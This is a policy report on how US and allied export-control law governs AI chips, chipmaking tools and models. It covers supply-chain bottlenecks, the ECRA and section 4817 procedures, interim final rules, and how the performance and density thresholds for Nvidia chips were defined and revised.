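# Legal frameworks for fast national export controls on bottleneck AI technologies

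## What export controls do and why speed matters

An export control is a rule that forbids anyone to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without the government's permission. States have long used such rules for weapons and for dual-use items, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. Since 2022 the United States and some of its allies have applied them to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, the machines that make those chips and, in 2026, a few of the models themselves. The aim is to slow or steer diffusion, which is the spread of a technology to new holders by any route, including sale, remote use, teaching, hiring or a company takeover. Governments can hope to do this because AI development depends on a small number of bottleneck technologies, which are goods, tools or know-how that few suppliers can provide.

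### Who supplies what

American firms design nearly all the specialised chips that run large AI models. According to *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington policy institute American Action Forum, Nvidia's chips accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Google's for 18 percent and Amazon's for 11 percent. China's Huawei had a small but growing share. Ownership is also concentrated. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

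Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to contract manufacturers, called foundries. The Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), while Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent. This count includes old and simple chips, so it probably understates TSMC's share of advanced chips.

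Foundries in turn depend on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML has developed commercial machines that use it. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML draws on about 5,100 suppliers, which helps explain why no other firm has copied them. Chip factories also need many other tools. American Action Forum attributes 41 percent of the value added across all chipmaking equipment to the United States, 24 percent to Europe and 24 percent to Japan.

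An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. Three companies make almost all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung took 50 and 33 percent of the revenue, and the American firm Micron took 18 percent, according to industry data reported in The Korea Herald's *Samsung narrows gap with SK hynix in HBM market in Q2* (2026). The models are at the end of the chain. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, from the American company OpenAI, led the general capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, which is also American.

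This concentration matters legally because a law reaches only the people and companies under a government's authority. If forty firms in twenty countries make a component, a state that forbids its own firms to sell it only shifts the sale to a foreign competitor, but if one firm makes it, a single legal order to that firm can cut off the buyer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology, the classic case for export controls. Each dual-use good on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

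No single government controls every link in the AI chip supply chain. The United States is strong in design, but it relies on the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication and South Korea for memory. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a report for the think tank CSIS, cites an American official who conceded after the first big chip controls in October 2022 that the controls would lose effect over time unless other countries joined.

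Export controls can also lose leverage as the target country builds its own suppliers. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters account of a prototype in Shenzhen that engineers built partly from second-hand ASML components. It generates EUV light but had made no working chips. Beijing's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues anchor their forecast in the late 2030s, but they are forecasting machines on a commercial scale, which is much harder to achieve than a working prototype. In October 2026, Jo still saw a large gap between China and ASML (*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). China may develop its own supply of memory sooner. The Chinese firm CXMT had 7 percent of the market for ordinary working memory by mid-2026, according to Herald Business'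 *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), and analysts cited there were watching how far its share offering would fund a move into high-bandwidth memory.

### The parts of a control

Whether a company may ship processors to a customer abroad depends on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it (the end user) and what the recipient will do with it (the end use). Some combinations of these facts trigger a licence requirement, which makes the export illegal unless the government authorises it. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Violators typically face a fine, prison or the loss of the right to export. Without such penalties, a determined seller could ignore the requirement.

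A licence requirement moves the decision to export from the seller to an official, so it is not quite a ban. How much trade it stops depends on the policy the official follows, which the government can tighten or loosen without changing the list of controlled goods.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for civilian and dual-use items. Allen and Goldston sort the American controls into four types by what triggers the licence requirement.

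Under a list-based control, the government publishes a list of items, usually defined by technical parameters, and anything that matches an entry may need a licence. In October 2022, for example, BIS added four entries for high-performance chips and related equipment and software.

An end-user control restricts exports based on who will receive them. BIS's Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Huawei is on the list, so a supplier may need a licence to sell Huawei a component that an unlisted company could buy without one.

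An end-use control, or catch-all, restricts items because of how they will be used, even if they appear on no list. The older American examples concern weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS added one for chipmaking, which required a licence to export otherwise uncontrolled items if they would help to make advanced chips in China. The original rule defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below and two classes of advanced memory.

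A services control applies based on who does the work. An American engineer needs a licence to maintain machines in an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if none of the machines or spare parts there are American.

Each type of control leaves a gap that another can fill. A list gives exporters a clear test, but chip designers can make products that fall just under its thresholds. An end-user list can restrict one company without restricting the rest of its country's trade, but that company may buy through a subsidiary or an intermediary. Catch-alls cover unlisted goods, but they depend on someone knowing what the buyer intends, which the buyer has reason to hide. The October 2022 package therefore combined several types. Most American allies cannot copy this combination. They can generally add items to their lists, but CSIS found that EU member states have no end-user list for exports, and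 that Japan's covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

### Three delays

People who call a control "fast" or "slow" may be talking about any of three intervals, and a law shortens only some of them.

The decision delay is the time between when a government could notice a risk and when it decides to act. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker chips that fell below the thresholds. BIS later judged that these gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it tightened the rule in October 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on a type of chip that had stayed legal until then. Better statutes would have done little to shorten this delay, because BIS already had the power to control the chips but still had to recognize the problem and decide how to respond.

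The legal delay runs from the decision to the day the rule becomes binding. It can be long even when a president has already made the decision. In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to set up a review of American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, which is a related tool rather than an export control. According to Allen and Goldston, the Treasury issued its final rule on 28 October 2024, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025, nearly seventeen months after the order. Legislators have more control over this delay than over the others, because it depends on which procedures a statute requires before a rule can take effect.

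The practical delay is the time between a control taking legal effect and a real change in what the other side has. Stockpiles and smuggling both lengthen it. In May 2024, nineteen months after the first chip controls, DeepSeek released a leading model that it had reportedly trained on Nvidia A100 chips bought before those controls began. In trade records for 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched customs records are weaker evidence than a seizure.

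A longer legal delay also lengthens the practical delay. If a government announces a control months before it comes into force, buyers will stock up in the meantime, and every chip they store postpones the practical effect. This is the best argument for a short legal delay, and it holds even where the risk is growing slowly.

In AI the risk is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If total sales to date also grow 2.5 times in a year, that year's sales are 1.5 times everything sold before it. So if a government acts a year late, a buyer whose purchases keep pace with the market will have acquired 60 percent of its total stock during the delay. Once the control takes effect, the same growth helps somewhat, because the buyer's fixed stockpile quickly shrinks relative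 to what everyone else is buying.

The window may be even shorter for models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models had six or seven months earlier. This estimate comes from a single index and covers only cyber skills. If it is roughly right, and a control on a closed model's hacking ability takes a year to put in place, an open-weight model with the same ability will already be free to download by then.

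### Why the international system is slow

Most allied countries built their export controls around four international groups, a system they did not design for this pace. Each group agrees on a list of sensitive items, which its members then control under their own national laws. Three of the groups cover nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and general dual-use goods, including chips and chipmaking tools.

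Wassenaar succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its Western European allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's members shared an adversary, and each could veto another's sale of a listed item. Even so, American Action Forum concludes that CoCom delayed its targets' technological development but did not prevent them from acquiring the technology. The members dissolved it in 1994, after the Cold War. Wassenaar followed in 1996 with a wider membership, including Russia, and let each state make its own licensing decisions.

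That history explains most of the slowness. Every participating state must agree before an item joins the list, and Russia is one of them. According to the CSIS report, this makes consensus on anything with geopolitical weight unfeasible. States can usually add items only once a year, and adding one can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. At the growth rate above, quarterly sales of AI computing power would rise almost sixteenfold in three years. Under the founding document, the arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which rules out a shared control aimed at China by name.

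Members can still act alone or with a few others. Some like-minded countries now coordinate controls outside the regime, an approach nicknamed "Wassenaar minus one", and the Netherlands and Japan both restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023 under their own laws. The treaty system is therefore not the cause of every allied delay. Allen and Goldston conclude that the allies generally have the legal power to control at least some advanced chips and equipment on their own, and that willingness and enforcement capacity also matter.

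### The price of advance powers

A government that wants to impose export controls within days cannot wait for its legislature to pass a law about each new chip. It needs an enabling statute, which lets the executive impose controls without returning to the legislature. In the United States, this is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Such statutes are hard to draft because legislators cannot describe a technology that does not exist yet. They instead describe reasons for acting, and reasons broad enough to cover unforeseen technologies will also cover many other things.

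China's Export Control Law of 2020 is an extreme case. Its catch-all covers any end use likely to endanger China's "national security or national interests", terms that the law leaves largely undefined, according to CSIS. Beijing can therefore use it to respond to almost anything, including a trade quarrel or a foreign company's politics, and exporters have little way to predict when it will.

Narrower wording is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. A power limited to weapons of mass destruction leaves little room for abuse, but on a plain reading it does not cover a chip factory. Narrow wording also does not guarantee restraint. When BIS required licences for American engineers in advanced Chinese chip plants, it relied on a power over support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that helping to make such chips "could involve" such support. Allen and Goldston call this judgment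 novel. It let BIS act without waiting for Congress, but it stretched a limit that legislators had written for a different danger.

Officials can also make mistakes with broad powers when they act in good faith. The chip thresholds of October 2022 were meant to stop China from training advanced models, but they didn't cover Nvidia's next products. Controls that are too broad hurt the exporting country's own firms, which bear the compliance costs and may lose customers to foreign rivals. Acting quickly makes both kinds of mistake more likely, because officials have less time to consult the engineers who would spot them.

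## The enabling statute: powers granted in advance

The American enabling statute for controls on civilian and dual-use exports is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on 13 August 2018. BIS implements it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that exporters follow. ECRA gives officials a general power to decide on a control and impose it the same day. It also contains a slower procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", which involves a study by several departments and public comment. BIS has made its major AI controls under the general power.

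### Before 2018

For most of its history, the President's power to control exports had an expiry date. After 1945, Congress kept extending the President's wartime control over exports, each time for a fixed period (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). The Export Control Act of 1949 set up the first comprehensive peacetime system, and Congress replaced that act with new ones in 1969 and 1979. An expiry date is meant to make legislators review a power before it continues, but from the 1970s Congress repeatedly let the act in force expire, and each time the President kept the controls running under another law.

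That other law was at first the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and later the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president who declares a national emergency regulate or prohibit nearly all foreign economic transactions. IEEPA was the legal basis for the whole dual-use system from 1994 to 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001, so even everyday licensing of machine tools and computer parts legally depended on a declared emergency.

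This kept the controls in force, but BIS had to rely on IEEPA for its penalties. ECRA raised the maximum civil penalty from $250,000 to $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, and gave BIS agents new authority to conduct undercover operations. It also gave the Entity List, which BIS had published since 1997, an explicit basis in statute. The rules for exporters barely changed. A month after enactment, the law firm Akin Gump noted in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) that ECRA codified long-standing BIS policies and required no changes to the EAR.

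The larger change was that ECRA has no expiry date, so BIS no longer has to worry about a lapse in the middle of a crisis. Under the 1979 act, controls based on foreign policy expired every year unless the administration renewed them and reported to Congress on how they helped. The Commerce Secretary also had to testify about them at least annually. Congress gave up both requirements in exchange for permanence. It may not have lost much, because the lapses since 1976 suggest that a president will use another power rather than let controls end, and that power may be broader than the expired law.

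### What the executive may control

Section 4812 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the President*, contains the first grant of power. It also imposes a duty, since the President "shall control" both the movement of items and certain work by Americans.

For items, the power covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It applies to anything "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", no matter who moves it. Congress did not name specific technologies, countries or performance levels in this provision, so it can cover lithography machine parts, memory chips, model weights and the technologies that replace them.

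Congress did list the kinds of work by American people and companies that the act covers. The list includes work on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical weapons precursors, and foreign maritime nuclear projects, as well as work for foreign military, security or intelligence services. It does not include chip factories, so BIS made a strained appeal to weapons of mass destruction in October 2022. Small edits to such a list can matter a great deal. The original act covered "foreign military intelligence services", but in December 2022 Congress inserted a comma and the words "security, or", which extended the provision from one type of agency to three. BIS proposed rules for all three in July 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

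Section 4813(a) puts the grant into practice by giving sixteen powers to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Paragraph 1 provides for the control list, and paragraph 2 for a list of foreign persons and end uses that pose a threat. The second list supports both the Entity List and catch-all controls. Paragraph 5 lets the Secretary require licences, attach conditions to them, and suspend or revoke them. Paragraph 10 lets officials seize a shipment they believe is about to leave illegally, and paragraph 16 allows any other necessary action that no law prohibits.

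Paragraph 15 matters most for speed. It lets BIS tell exporters that they need a licence "either individually by specific notice or through amendment to any regulation". An individual notice, known as an "is informed" letter, binds the company that receives it. The Commerce Department used an order of this kind against the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026. Paragraph 15 does not require BIS to publish the notice, hold a hearing first or set an end date, and its wording does not limit notices to items already on the control list.

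### Exemption from ordinary administrative law

An agency can use a rulemaking power quickly only if the required procedure is short. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, in title 5 of the US Code, most American agencies must publish a draft rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and then normally wait thirty days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. The Act also lets people harmed by a rule ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary.

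Section 4821(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the government's functions under ECRA from sections 551 and 553 to 559 of title 5, which cover rule-making and formal hearings, and from sections 701 to 706, which cover review in court. There are exceptions for civil penalties and for ECRA's separate rules on foreign boycotts. An exporter therefore has a right to a hearing before paying a fine, but not before a control closes a market. Exporters can still bring constitutional claims, but they mostly cannot bring the more common claim that an agency ignored the evidence.

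ECRA sets no minimum interval between decision and legal effect, so a control under the general power can bind on the day BIS makes it. However, section 4821(c) requires the President to notify one Senate and one House committee in advance of any proposed amendment to the EAR and to explain it. Congress did not specify how many days in advance, so on a plain reading notice the evening before would be enough. A letter to a single company does not amend the EAR, so it seems to require no notice.

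Congress set waiting periods elsewhere in ECRA. The government must give congressional committees thirty days' notice before licensing certain exports to a state that supports terrorism, and in some cases forty-five days' notice before removing a country from the list of such states. Both periods apply when the government loosens a control, and there is no fixed waiting period for tightening one.

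The exemption probably makes rules somewhat less accurate, since engineers lose their usual chance to correct a draft. BIS can still ask for comments, and often does, but under the general power it can wait until after the rule has taken effect.

### The slower procedure for emerging technology

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code, which officials call section 1758 after its number in the original act, came from a reform of foreign investment screening. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks, and parties to certain deals involving "critical technologies" must notify it. Parties could avoid this requirement if the technology was too new to be on any control list. Fergusson and colleagues quote the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Edward Royce, who said the bill would close gaps that might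 let AI and advanced semiconductors reach Beijing.

The procedure begins with a standing process, led by the President, in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that existing control lists do not cover. They draw on public and classified information, CFIUS cases and advisory committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread. The process must also include a notice and comment period, a step that section 4821 removes elsewhere.

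Once the departments have identified a technology, BIS must set appropriate controls. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to any country under an American embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. The State Department must also propose that the relevant multilateral group control the technology. If the group has not done so after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies keeping the American controls.

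Subsection (b)(1) allows "interim controls" without waiting for a full regulation, for example by informing a person that an export needs a licence. But it covers technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the comment period is part of subsection (a). On the most natural reading, an interim control avoids the months of drafting after identification but not the months or years before it. BIS could try a looser reading in an emergency, but it has little reason to, because paragraph 15 of section 4813(a) already lets it impose a licence requirement by letter without any identification.

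Section 4817 also has exceptions. BIS may not use it on material that IEEPA protects, chiefly publications and other information, or where another statute forbids the control. Congress then described five kinds of transaction for which BIS may require a licence but does not have to:

- the sale of a finished item, with its accompanying technology, that the seller generally offers to customers;
- the sale of a product together with integration services that the seller generally offers;
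- the transfer of equipment and the know-how to operate it, if the recipient could not use the equipment to make critical technologies;
- purchases from a foreign supplier that gains no right to use the American buyer's technology for anything else;
- contributions to bodies that set technical standards.

The exception for finished items seems to cover an AI chip that a company sells to any buyer. Even a completed study might therefore have left the most important bottleneck technology without a compulsory licence requirement.

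### What BIS did with section 4817

BIS began in November 2018 with an advance notice, which is a request for views before a draft rule exists. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for a congressional commission on China, counts 45 sample technologies in the notice, including neural networks, computer vision and AI chips. The notice drew 246 responses. A notice on foundational technologies followed in August 2020 and drew 54. In that notice, BIS suggested no particular technologies and asked the public how to define the term. Almost four years after enactment, BIS had not identified any foundational technologies, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law.

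The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page lists every control made under the section, of which there were 47 in December 2026. Forty-six of these carried out agreements in multilateral groups: 31 in the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, and 15 in Wassenaar. One rule on precursor chemicals accounts for 24 of the 47. The entries closest to the AI supply chain are software for designing EUV lithography masks, a technology for polishing silicon wafers, and software for designing chips with an advanced type of transistor. The list contains no AI chips, lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory or general-purpose AI models.

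The United States imposed only one of the 47 on its own, and it is also the only one aimed at AI. On 6 January 2020 BIS restricted software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images, such as satellite photographs. BIS put the software in a temporary category of the control list, where controls last one year at a time, and renewed the control twice while the government asked Wassenaar's members to adopt it. They did not reach consensus, and the control expired in January 2023. Section 4817 did not require it to expire, since the section allows an agency to continue a control alone after three years.

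Other cases suggest how long the legal process takes. For software that runs DNA synthesisers, BIS published a draft rule in November 2020 and the final rule eleven months later, in October 2021, almost three years after the first notice. A rule on four marine toxins took about eight months from draft to final version. BIS moved faster when other governments had already agreed on the wording. For example, it turned the Australia Group's decisions of February 2020 into American rules that June.

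In 2021 people disagreed openly about whether this record was a failure. Rafaelof wrote that the Commerce Department had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". Three months later BIS's acting head, Jeremy Pelter, replied in *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter* (2021) that critics had misunderstood the task. Pelter said BIS was adding technologies to its existing control list, not creating a separate one, and had already added 37. Pelter was right about the form of the list, since section 4817 does not call for a separate one. The count is less persuasive, because all but one of the 37 came from multilateral groups, and Pelter acknowledged that BIS had done much of its work on emerging technologies through those groups before ECRA existed.

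### Why BIS used it so little

The technologies were part of the difficulty. Pelter argued that exporters need to understand exactly what a control covers, which is hard to specify while a field's useful results are still unknown. The agencies that fund such research often have no part in export control. The expert committee that was meant to help first met under its new mandate in May 2020, twenty-one months after enactment. BIS was also short of staff. GAO found that the branch that writes the rules and reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

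The statute's vocabulary caused further delay. ECRA does not define "emerging" or "foundational" technologies or treat them differently, but BIS tried to sort technologies into the two categories. In May 2022, BIS concluded that this sorting had sometimes delayed controls, according to *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS then replaced both terms with "Section 1758 technologies", hoping to speed up the work, according to Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction*. It has added only nine entries since, none of them after December 2024, so the vocabulary was probably not the main obstacle.

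BIS's preference for acting with allies seems to have mattered more. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that Pelter told the commission BIS would not abandon multilateral work just to publish controls more quickly. A unilateral control can shift sales to foreign competitors, and Pelter gave satellites as an example. In 1999 the United States put commercial spacecraft under its strict munitions rules, while other countries did not. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. Other causes may have contributed to the fall. The argument is still sound wherever good foreign substitutes exist, but it is much weaker for bottleneck technologies.

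BIS's most recent entry, for machines that synthesise peptides, followed this reasoning. *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a presentation by BIS officials Gonzalez and Koren, explains that the machines could become a simpler way to make some toxins. A committee of several departments reviews each candidate's maturity, dangers, market and foreign suppliers. Firms based in Britain and Sweden also made synthesisers, so BIS judged that it had to work with partners, and the control came through the Australia Group. The expert committee's topics for 2025, listed in the same presentation, were advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum technology and space, and did not include AI.

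Officials also had easier tools. Rafaelof observed that the government had come to favour the Entity List over controls on technologies, and by September 2021 the list included about 420 Chinese entities. BIS likewise used its general power to impose the October 2022 chip controls. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, suggests that agencies also held back from controlling AI software because many such controls would not work. That may be true of software that anyone can copy, but it does not explain why BIS also bypassed section 4817 for hardware, which it controlled heavily from 2022. A simpler explanation is that officials with an urgent problem choose the power that does not require a study and a comment period.

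The delay also affected investment screening, because identified technologies trigger mandatory CFIUS filings. American AI start-ups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. Rafaelof argues that clear definitions would probably have forced some of those investors to notify CFIUS. Without those definitions, foreign investment, one route by which technology spreads, was screened less closely than Congress had intended.

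### The choices in any such law

A legislature that grants a power over exports in advance must decide what triggers it, what it covers, who uses it, whom they must consult, how strong the evidence must be, how exporters learn of a control, how long the control lasts, and what is reported to the legislature. The table compares ECRA's general power with section 4817 on each choice.

| Choice | General power (sections 4812 and 4813) | Emerging technology (section 4817) |
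|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Broad policy goals; no declared emergency | Technology "essential to the national security" |
| Scope | Any item under US jurisdiction; Americans' work in listed fields | Technology that existing lists do not cover |
| Who decides | The President, acting through Commerce | Departments identify; Commerce sets the control |
| Consultation | State, Defense and Energy | The same departments, expert advisers and the public |
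| Standard of proof | None | None, but three factors to weigh |
| Publication | Regulation, or notice to one person | Comment period; interim notice to one person possible |
| Duration | No end date | No end date; optional review after three years without multilateral adoption |
| Reporting | Advance notice of rule changes to two committees; annual report | Report every 180 days to eight committees |

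The missing standard of proof is the most serious gap. Under section 4811 of the U.S. Code, *Statement of policy*, the government may use export controls "only to the extent necessary" for the listed purposes and after "full consideration" of the effect on the American economy. This resembles a legal test, but the exemption in section 4821 leaves exporters with almost no way to enforce it. The EAR partly fill the gap for the Entity List, since BIS must reasonably believe that a party is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. But BIS can amend that standard because it is in a regulation.

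ECRA requires Commerce to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before it uses its powers under section 4813, but gives none of them a veto. This helps when controls are needed fast, since a single reluctant department cannot block them. However, it also makes the quality of the decision depend heavily on Commerce, which is also responsible for promoting American trade.

Section 4817 sets deadlines for reports to Congress, but it does not require BIS to accept or reject a candidate technology by any particular date. GAO counted ten of these reports by June 2025, when about thirteen would have been due. A country that wants a careful procedure to produce results could set a deadline for decisions and let a temporary control apply until then.

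Controls under ECRA last until someone removes them. The closest thing to a built-in check is section 4813(a)(6), which requires a process for determining whether foreign suppliers have made a control ineffective. Assessing foreign supply can lead to either removing or adding controls. In 2015, BIS lifted its national security controls on a type of etching tool used in chip production after visits to a Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used its tools. In 2023, it added controls on newer, more precise types that only Wassenaar members could supply.

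Congress has sometimes chosen a fixed term instead. The No Technology for Terror Act of 2024, which extended controls on exports to Iran, limited that authority to seven years. Under BIS's temporary category, which it used for the image-analysis software, officials must decide every year whether to extend a control while they seek allied support. ECRA does not require any such review of controls under the general power. Adding one would not lengthen the legal delay before a control takes effect, because the review period would start only then.

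## Rules that take effect immediately

BIS usually uses its general power under ECRA by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS has considered public comments. The AI chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 were both interim final rules. The first began to take effect on the day of its release, and the second a month after its release. BIS later had to correct both. The worst flaw in the first rule was a test that Nvidia could pass by slowing down one feature of its chips, and this flaw remained for a year.

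### From draft to binding rule

To add an item to the control list, BIS drafts an entry with its own code. In October 2022 it created 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. An entry sets out the technical parameters, the reason for control and the destinations that require a licence. BIS must also decide which standing exemptions apply and how its staff will treat applications. For most exports under the new entries it chose a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement almost a ban. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. It did not publish a draft for general comment.

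The text then goes to the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which BIS must consult. A rule labelled a "significant regulatory action", as the October 2023 rule was, also goes to the White House budget office, which normally has up to 90 days to review it. These reviews are not public. The docket number of the October 2022 rule, 220930-0204, seems to begin with a date. If it does, the Commerce Department registered the text on 30 September, a week before release.

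Next the Office of the Federal Register puts an advance copy on public inspection. This filing legally counts as notice to everyone, so a rule can bind exporters before it is printed in the Federal Register. BIS can also give each part of a rule its own starting date. In 2022, the controls on chipmaking equipment began on 7 October, those on work by Americans in Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October (Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls*, 2022).

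| Step | October 2022 rule | October 2023 chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text released | 7 October 2022 (day 0) | 17 October 2023 (day 0) |
| Public inspection | 7 October (day 0) | 18 October (day 1) |
| Printed in the Federal Register | 13 October (day 6) | 25 October (day 8) |
| Chip controls take effect | 21 October (day 14) | 17 November (day 31) |
| First deadline for comments | 12 December (day 66) | 18 December (day 62) |
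| Extended deadline | 31 January 2023 (day 116) | 17 January 2024 (day 92) |
| Main corrections released | 17 October 2023 (day 375) | 4 April 2024 (day 170) |

The dates in the table mattered less for Nvidia, the most important supplier. BIS had already sent the company a letter in August 2022 ordering it to get a licence before selling its A100 chip to China. On 23 October 2023, six days after the release of the second rule, the government told Nvidia that the new requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips.

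Public comments are considered after a rule takes effect. BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and answered them when it issued the 2023 rule. It can amend a rule before this process ends. In January 2023, before the comment period had closed, BIS extended the controls to Macau because goods might pass through it to the rest of China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it used this procedure because the "urgent need" to counter China's actions ruled out the separate procedure for emerging technology, which would include a notice and comment period. The exemption in section 4821 made this choice possible.

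### Where to draw the line

A list-based control on AI chips needs a number that separates the chips used to train large models from ordinary ones. The main number in the American rules is total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length puts both on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit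 numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

The 2022 rule used an earlier version of this measure, called "bits x TOPS". A chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included this interconnect speed because companies train large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results.

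Nvidia's A100 barely met both tests. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992 (312 × 16), 4 percent over the limit. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By early November 2022, about a month after the rule came out, Nvidia had a replacement for the Chinese market, the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer H100, cutting the interconnect from 900 to 400, and sold the result as the H800. The H800's TPP was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it stayed off the list because a chip had to meet both tests.

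A slower interconnect makes chips wait for each other, but engineers can partly make up for this by arranging the work so the chips communicate less. This is probably why BIS found the substitutes nearly as good for training. In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect test (National Law Review, 2023), so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip on the list.

But a designer could divide a large chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and a buyer could buy more of them. BIS's 2023 rule, which Baker McKenzie described as a counter to this workaround, added a second measure called performance density. This is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres. Dividing a chip leaves its density unchanged. The A100 covers 826 square millimetres and has a density of 6.0, and each half would have a TPP of 2,496 on 413 square millimetres,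 which gives the same density. The rule lists any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it would catch halves and thirds of an A100. Quarters would fall below the TPP threshold, but the buyer would need four times as many chips and far more wiring to connect them.

BIS also created a lower tier for mid-range data-centre chips. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these to China without a licence if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

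The next table applies the two rules to four of Nvidia's chips, using the company's specifications and reported chip sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Listed | Listed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not listed | Listed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Not listed | Listed |
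| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | Not listed | Not listed |

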